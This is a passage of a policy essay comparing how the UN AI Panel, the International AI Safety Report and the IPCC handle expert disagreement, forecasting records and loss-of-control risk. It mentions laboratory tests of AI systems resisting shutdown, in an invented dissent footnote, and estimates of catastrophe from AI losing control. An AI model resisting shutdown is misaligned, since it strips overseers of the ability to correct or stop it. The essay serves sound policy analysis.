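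The charge fits the passages on loss of control and future progress, but not the one on jobs, where the Panel put conflicting results side by side. Tucker and colleagues don't name a finding where the text concealed disagreement among members. They also quote the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point", which is stronger than the original. They write that the Panel has an explicit mandate to document disagreements. Those words come from the Panel's own description of its task and aren't in the founding resolution, so the Panel fell short of its own standard but didn't break a rule.

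Tucker and colleagues also complain that catastrophic risk gets much more attention than the everyday harms and inequalities of existing AI, and that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the most prominent members. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* goes further, naming Bengio and saying the report reflects his concern with existential risk. Ressa's phrase "floor of our concern" suggests the opposite bias. Both could be accurate, since a report can give catastrophic risk a lot of space and still describe it more mildly than some members would.

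Three of the critics' five proposals concern disagreement:

- publish how the Panel reaches conclusions, including what counts as consensus and what happens to minority positions
- publish records of its deliberations
- set out competing views with the basis for each, using calibrated language.

The first would have almost no downside. The second could make members more guarded, especially those whose governments are watching. Releasing drafts and comments only at the end, as the IPCC does, might be a better compromise. The third would help readers most, and the Panel's passage on jobs shows that members can already do much of it.

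The other two proposals are about interests and funding. Oweke notes that four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology firms. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts after Byline Times, a British newspaper, investigated the Panel's links to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The Panel doesn't appear to have answered its critics about disagreement or published any rules for handling it. In June, Bengio had told the Assembly that the Panel hoped to refine its processes and might find a way to consult outside experts. Its first full annual report is due in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027.

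### Who can stop a sentence

The table compares the two AI assessments with an IPCC summary. The entries for the Safety Report are based on the rules for its first two publications.

| | IPCC summary | International AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line, with the authors | The chair | The 40 members, by "broad consensus" |
| Who can block a sentence | In practice, a determined government; authors can refuse wording that the chapters don't support | The chair | The founding resolution sets no rule |
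| What governments do | Negotiate the wording | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint the members and hear briefings |
| Who can record dissent | Governments | Members of the advisory panel | No formal right for anyone |
| Where dissent appears | Footnotes or the minutes | Footnotes or an appendix | A general disclaimer |

Governments deleted findings from the IPCC's summary in Berlin, but they can't do this to either AI assessment. Someone can still leave findings out, and in the Safety Report that is the chair, who can keep a finding that all 32 nominees dislike or drop one that they all want. The rules don't require the chair to explain such a decision, and a footnote is the only protection for those who are overruled, so much depends on the chair's fairness.

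The most stubborn member of the UN AI Panel may hold the power. If contested findings needed the most negotiation, as Ressa said, a scientist who kept objecting could have weakened a sentence, much as a delegation does at the IPCC. A member who gave in would have had no footnote in which to record their disagreement. Before the Panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that an advisory council review the annual report and add footnotes.

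Both AI bodies work much faster because they leave governments out of the drafting. The UN AI Panel published its first report less than five months after its members took office, while an IPCC cycle takes six or seven years. A slower process would have been a serious handicap. The Panel's figures ran only to May 2026, and Ressa said that by the launch on 1 July, May already felt like a while ago.

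The drawback is that no government has agreed to any sentence in either assessment. The Panel reports, for example, that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers, and warns that such concentration could undermine democratic accountability. The US government can dismiss that warning without contradicting anything it has approved. IPCC-style approval would make dismissing it more awkward but, as the dispute over the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C showed, not impossible.

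## What the climate experience implies for assessing AI risk

Anyone who thinks consensus led the IPCC to understate climate change might expect international reports on AI to understate its dangers too. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) reason partly along these lines in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, written for the Carnegie Endowment and an Oxford research group. They note that critics accuse the IPCC of making "overly optimistic predictions" for the sake of political compromise. They think the risk of this is greatest when experts have to estimate the likelihood of uncertain outcomes, as they must in much of an AI assessment.

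The climate part of this argument is weaker than it sounds, because the IPCC neglected the upper tail of some ranges but its central estimates have not generally been too low. Whether an AI panel would also neglect the upper tail depends on whether it faces the same pressures.

### Which pressures carry over

Governments can't edit either of the existing AI reports, and it is hard to predict what changes they would push for if they could. Pouget and colleagues expected a narrow focus on risk to frustrate countries that want to build their own AI industries, including China and France. They thought Britain and the United States might worry that other topics would dilute the discussion of risk.

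The United States has since declined to back the 2026 Safety Report and voted against appointing the UN AI Panel's members. But in June 2026 it suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. A government that has to defend such controls has little reason to play down what the models can do. Saudi Arabia defended much the same interest at the IPCC for three decades, whereas American policy on AI has been inconsistent within two years.

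Pressure to speak with one voice also exists in AI, but it can favour alarm. In 2023, researchers and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, agreeing that reducing this risk "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sign next to someone who puts it at 50%. The list of names doesn't show how many people found the idea far-fetched and didn't sign. By contrast, an IPCC author who dislikes a sentence is in the room and can get it weakened. The UN AI Panel is closer to the IPCC, because its 40 members had to settle on one text.

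There is some evidence that people in AI are also penalized for sounding alarmed. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Coxon describes the same gap between private belief and public statement that Hansen noticed among climate scientists in the 1980s. Each claim rests on one person's account of what colleagues say. Coxon's post drew 24 million views, so alarm can bring attention as well as ridicule.

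The penalty for alarm has probably shrunk, too. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. A researcher who shares a majority view risks much less than John Mercer did when he warned about West Antarctica in 1978. Some critics of AI assessments, including Ireland's nominee in 2024 and the Umeå researchers in 2026, think the assessments dwell too much on the worst outcomes. Nobody has measured which penalty is larger, so this premise doesn't predict which way AI assessments will err.

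### A record of slow forecasts

Climate scientists can check decades of projections against thermometers. The record for AI is much shorter, but it leans more clearly in one direction.

In 2022, 169 experts and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions whose answers are now known. On four measures of AI progress, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had thought 8.6% likely and the superforecasters 2.3%. The four misses are not independent, because they all reflect advances in the same language models. But the participants weren't just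 cautious about technology in general, since they expected machines to remove 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did.

Older surveys of AI researchers, now mainly of historical interest, erred the same way by underestimating AI progress. In 2022, researchers expected AI to write simple Python code by about 2027, and a year later they moved the date to 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* judges that AI could definitely do it by 2024. In December 2024, over 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

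Newer forecasts have gone out of date even faster. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert answered 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, a new model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

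Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores a group that did better, 421 people recruited mostly through a newsletter and social media. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on a test of very hard mathematics and somewhat too high on a test of software repair. They expected three leading AI companies to reach combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also overestimated, by a factor of about three, how many Americans would name technology as the country's biggest problem. Three-quarters of the group thought machines that outperform humans at every task had more than a 10% chance of leading to something like human extinction. So people who were unusually worried about AI didn't, on the whole, exaggerate how fast it would improve in the short run.

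None of these forecasters had to agree on a text, so consensus can't explain why so many of them underestimated the pace of AI progress. An assessment that polled experts privately in 2022 would also have underestimated it. Todd, whose own forecasts on the panel were mostly too low, blames ordinary mistakes, such as giving too much weight to the possibility that a recent speed-up would fade.

Underestimating progress is also different from underestimating danger, although the two are connected. In the survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose an expert holds both of those numbers and, ignoring anything in between, thinks rapid progress is 20% likely.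 The overall risk is then

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

If the expert later raises their estimate of the chance of rapid progress to 60%, the risk nearly doubles to 6.8%, even though their opinion of how dangerous a given kind of AI would be has not changed. A panel whose knowledge of AI capabilities is out of date could therefore understate the risk even if no one softened the report's wording.

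No one can yet check the 2% and 10% figures. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risks. Cooke's method, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions, would therefore not show whether to trust the worried experts or the relaxed ones.

### How far apart the experts are

Surveys can hide disagreement as well as reveal it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, experts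 typically give a 25% chance that it will happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

That range is wide, but it seems to describe how unsure a typical expert is, not how much experts differ. The headline would be the same whether everyone on the panel gave those three dates or some expected AGI in the 2030s and others in the 2070s.

Other results from the same panel show more of the disagreement. Participants rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among those who answered both in mid-2025 and nine months later, the experts' average rose by only 0.2. But after seeing the same nine months of AI progress, 15% of participants had raised their ratings by more than a level and 11% had lowered theirs by more than a level.

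The minority can also be closer to the truth than the median. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, median forecasts for a hard programming test were low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% by 2030. Todd puts the actual score at 53% by the end of 2025. A report that gave only the median would have omitted the forecasts that were nearly right.

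Experts differ far more about catastrophe. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, an older exercise, reports forecasts from 22 people. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The organisers chose participants who were known to disagree, so these figures show how wide the range is but not how many people hold each view.

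A 2023 survey sampled far more researchers (2,778). Headlines reduced their answers to a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* treated even that figure as too alarming. But Grace and Sandkühler, who led the survey, report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording of the question. For the wording that produced 51%, the median was at least 10%, twice the figure in the headlines. A panel that publishes a distribution of estimates therefore has to print the exact question with it.

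### Two designs for an AI assessment

Pouget and colleagues doubt that one institution can be quick, rigorous and acceptable to every government, so they propose two reports. The UN would produce a broad report on AI's benefits and risks in cycles of several years, with governments helping to shape the text as they do at the IPCC. Independent academics would write the second at least once a year, covering only the risks of the most advanced systems, and governments would do little more than endorse the list of questions. A body outside the UN, such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development or the International Science Council, would host this second report.

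Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, try to combine speed and government involvement in a single report. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would draft it every year, and a council of 40 elected governments would then review it. Any of these governments could add a footnote of dissent, but the experts' wording would stand unless a two-thirds majority (27 votes) changed it. The experts would also follow a norm of including "all credible positions".

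| | Speed | Legitimacy | Candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow UN report (Pouget and colleagues) | Several years per report | High, since every government can take part | Lowest, since governments can soften the text |
| Fast independent report (Pouget and colleagues) | A year or less | Weak among governments with no part in it | High, including forecasts |
| Council with two-thirds votes (Morse and colleagues) | One year | Moderate, since 40 governments review the text | Fairly high, since few governments can't change the text alone |

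Slowness is a particular problem in assessing AI. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* describes how researchers at the AI Futures Project moved their AGI forecasts later during 2025, and two of them then moved theirs sooner in 2026. A UN report that took five years to produce could contain a view that its authors had abandoned and then returned to in the meantime. Delay matters less for subjects that change more slowly, such as how schools or labour laws adapt.

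If the UN report and the independent report differ, a government that dislikes the independent one could cite the UN one, which it helped to write and which would probably be milder. Pouget and colleagues want the two bodies to cooperate, but warn that pressure to harmonise the findings could compromise the independent report.

The UN chose an annual report written by scientists alone instead of either design. Pouget and colleagues had advised against a purely scientific process under the UN, predicting that it might dilute the content on AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The prediction about dilution looks wrong so far, since critics complain that the Panel's first report gives catastrophic risk too much space. The prediction about legitimacy has held up better, at least for the United States, which voted against the Panel's members. Velasco, who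 heads AI policy at a UN office, and colleagues argue that a General Assembly mandate brings universal recognition, but the American vote is an early counterexample.

The voting rule that Morse and colleagues propose would have changed the outcome of a dispute like the one in Berlin, where 13 governments recorded reservations about the income groups. On a council of 40, 13 governments could have added footnotes but would have needed 27 votes to delete a figure. With one more ally, they could have withheld approval from the whole report, because approval also takes two-thirds if the council can't reach consensus. A bloc of 14 could use that threat to extract changes before any vote. Governments outside the council could neither vote nor add footnotes.

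Including "all credible positions" is a good norm, but someone has to decide which positions are credible, and Morse and colleagues want the experts to adopt the annual report by consensus. Under this norm, the UN AI Panel would at least have had to discuss whether to include the view that AI has reached a plateau, but members who found that view baseless could still have kept it out.

### One question in three formats

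The chance of losing control of AI systems is the closest AI parallel to the fast ice processes that the IPCC left out of its 2007 sea-level table. The UN AI Panel gives figures for who owns the computing power and how employment has changed, but describes loss of control only in words. As with the sea-level table, readers may remember the figures and forget the accompanying text.

The Panel wrote that the risk "grows significantly". Readers learn from this that the risk is increasing but not how large it is, so the sentence gives a government little help in deciding how much to spend on reducing the risk.

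A footnoted dissent would add a reason for the disagreement. No member of either AI body has published one on this question, but an invented example could read: "One member considers that laboratory tests of resistance to shutdown do not show how deployed systems behave." A minister's adviser could take that objection to the authors and ask for evidence from outside the laboratory. The footnote would not show whether the member is alone or a third of the field agrees, and a colleague who is just as unhappy with the sentence, but thinks it too mild, might not have written a footnote.

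A published distribution would show how far apart the estimates are and what that gap implies. No large survey includes a question specifically about loss of control, so this section uses the 20% and 0.12% from the adversarial collaboration instead. They are an imperfect substitute because people could cause a catastrophe with AI they fully control, and could lose control of a system without a catastrophe.

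The cost test from the Atlantic example applies here too. A precaution that costs a thousandth of the loss it would prevent passes for both groups, since even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is above 0.1%. One that costs a hundredth passes only for the concerned group. A government could therefore adopt the cheapest measures without settling the dispute. Averaging the two estimates would give about 10%, more than 80 times the sceptics' estimate, and would hide which measures pass for both groups.

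Numbers are even more useful when the experts explain them. In the 2026 survey on catastrophic risk, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether AI would kill as many as a tenth of humanity, and some thought that smaller disasters would push governments to act first. Governments can use these explanations, for example, to decide in advance which kinds of accident would trigger new rules.

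Distributions also need summaries, and people will argue about the summaries. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the Forecasting Research Institute's post about a February 2026 survey made superforecasters sound more bullish about AI than the full report did. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but readers can check its claim by comparing the post with the full report. They can't check the UN AI Panel's sentence on loss of control in the same way, because the Panel has published no estimates from its members.
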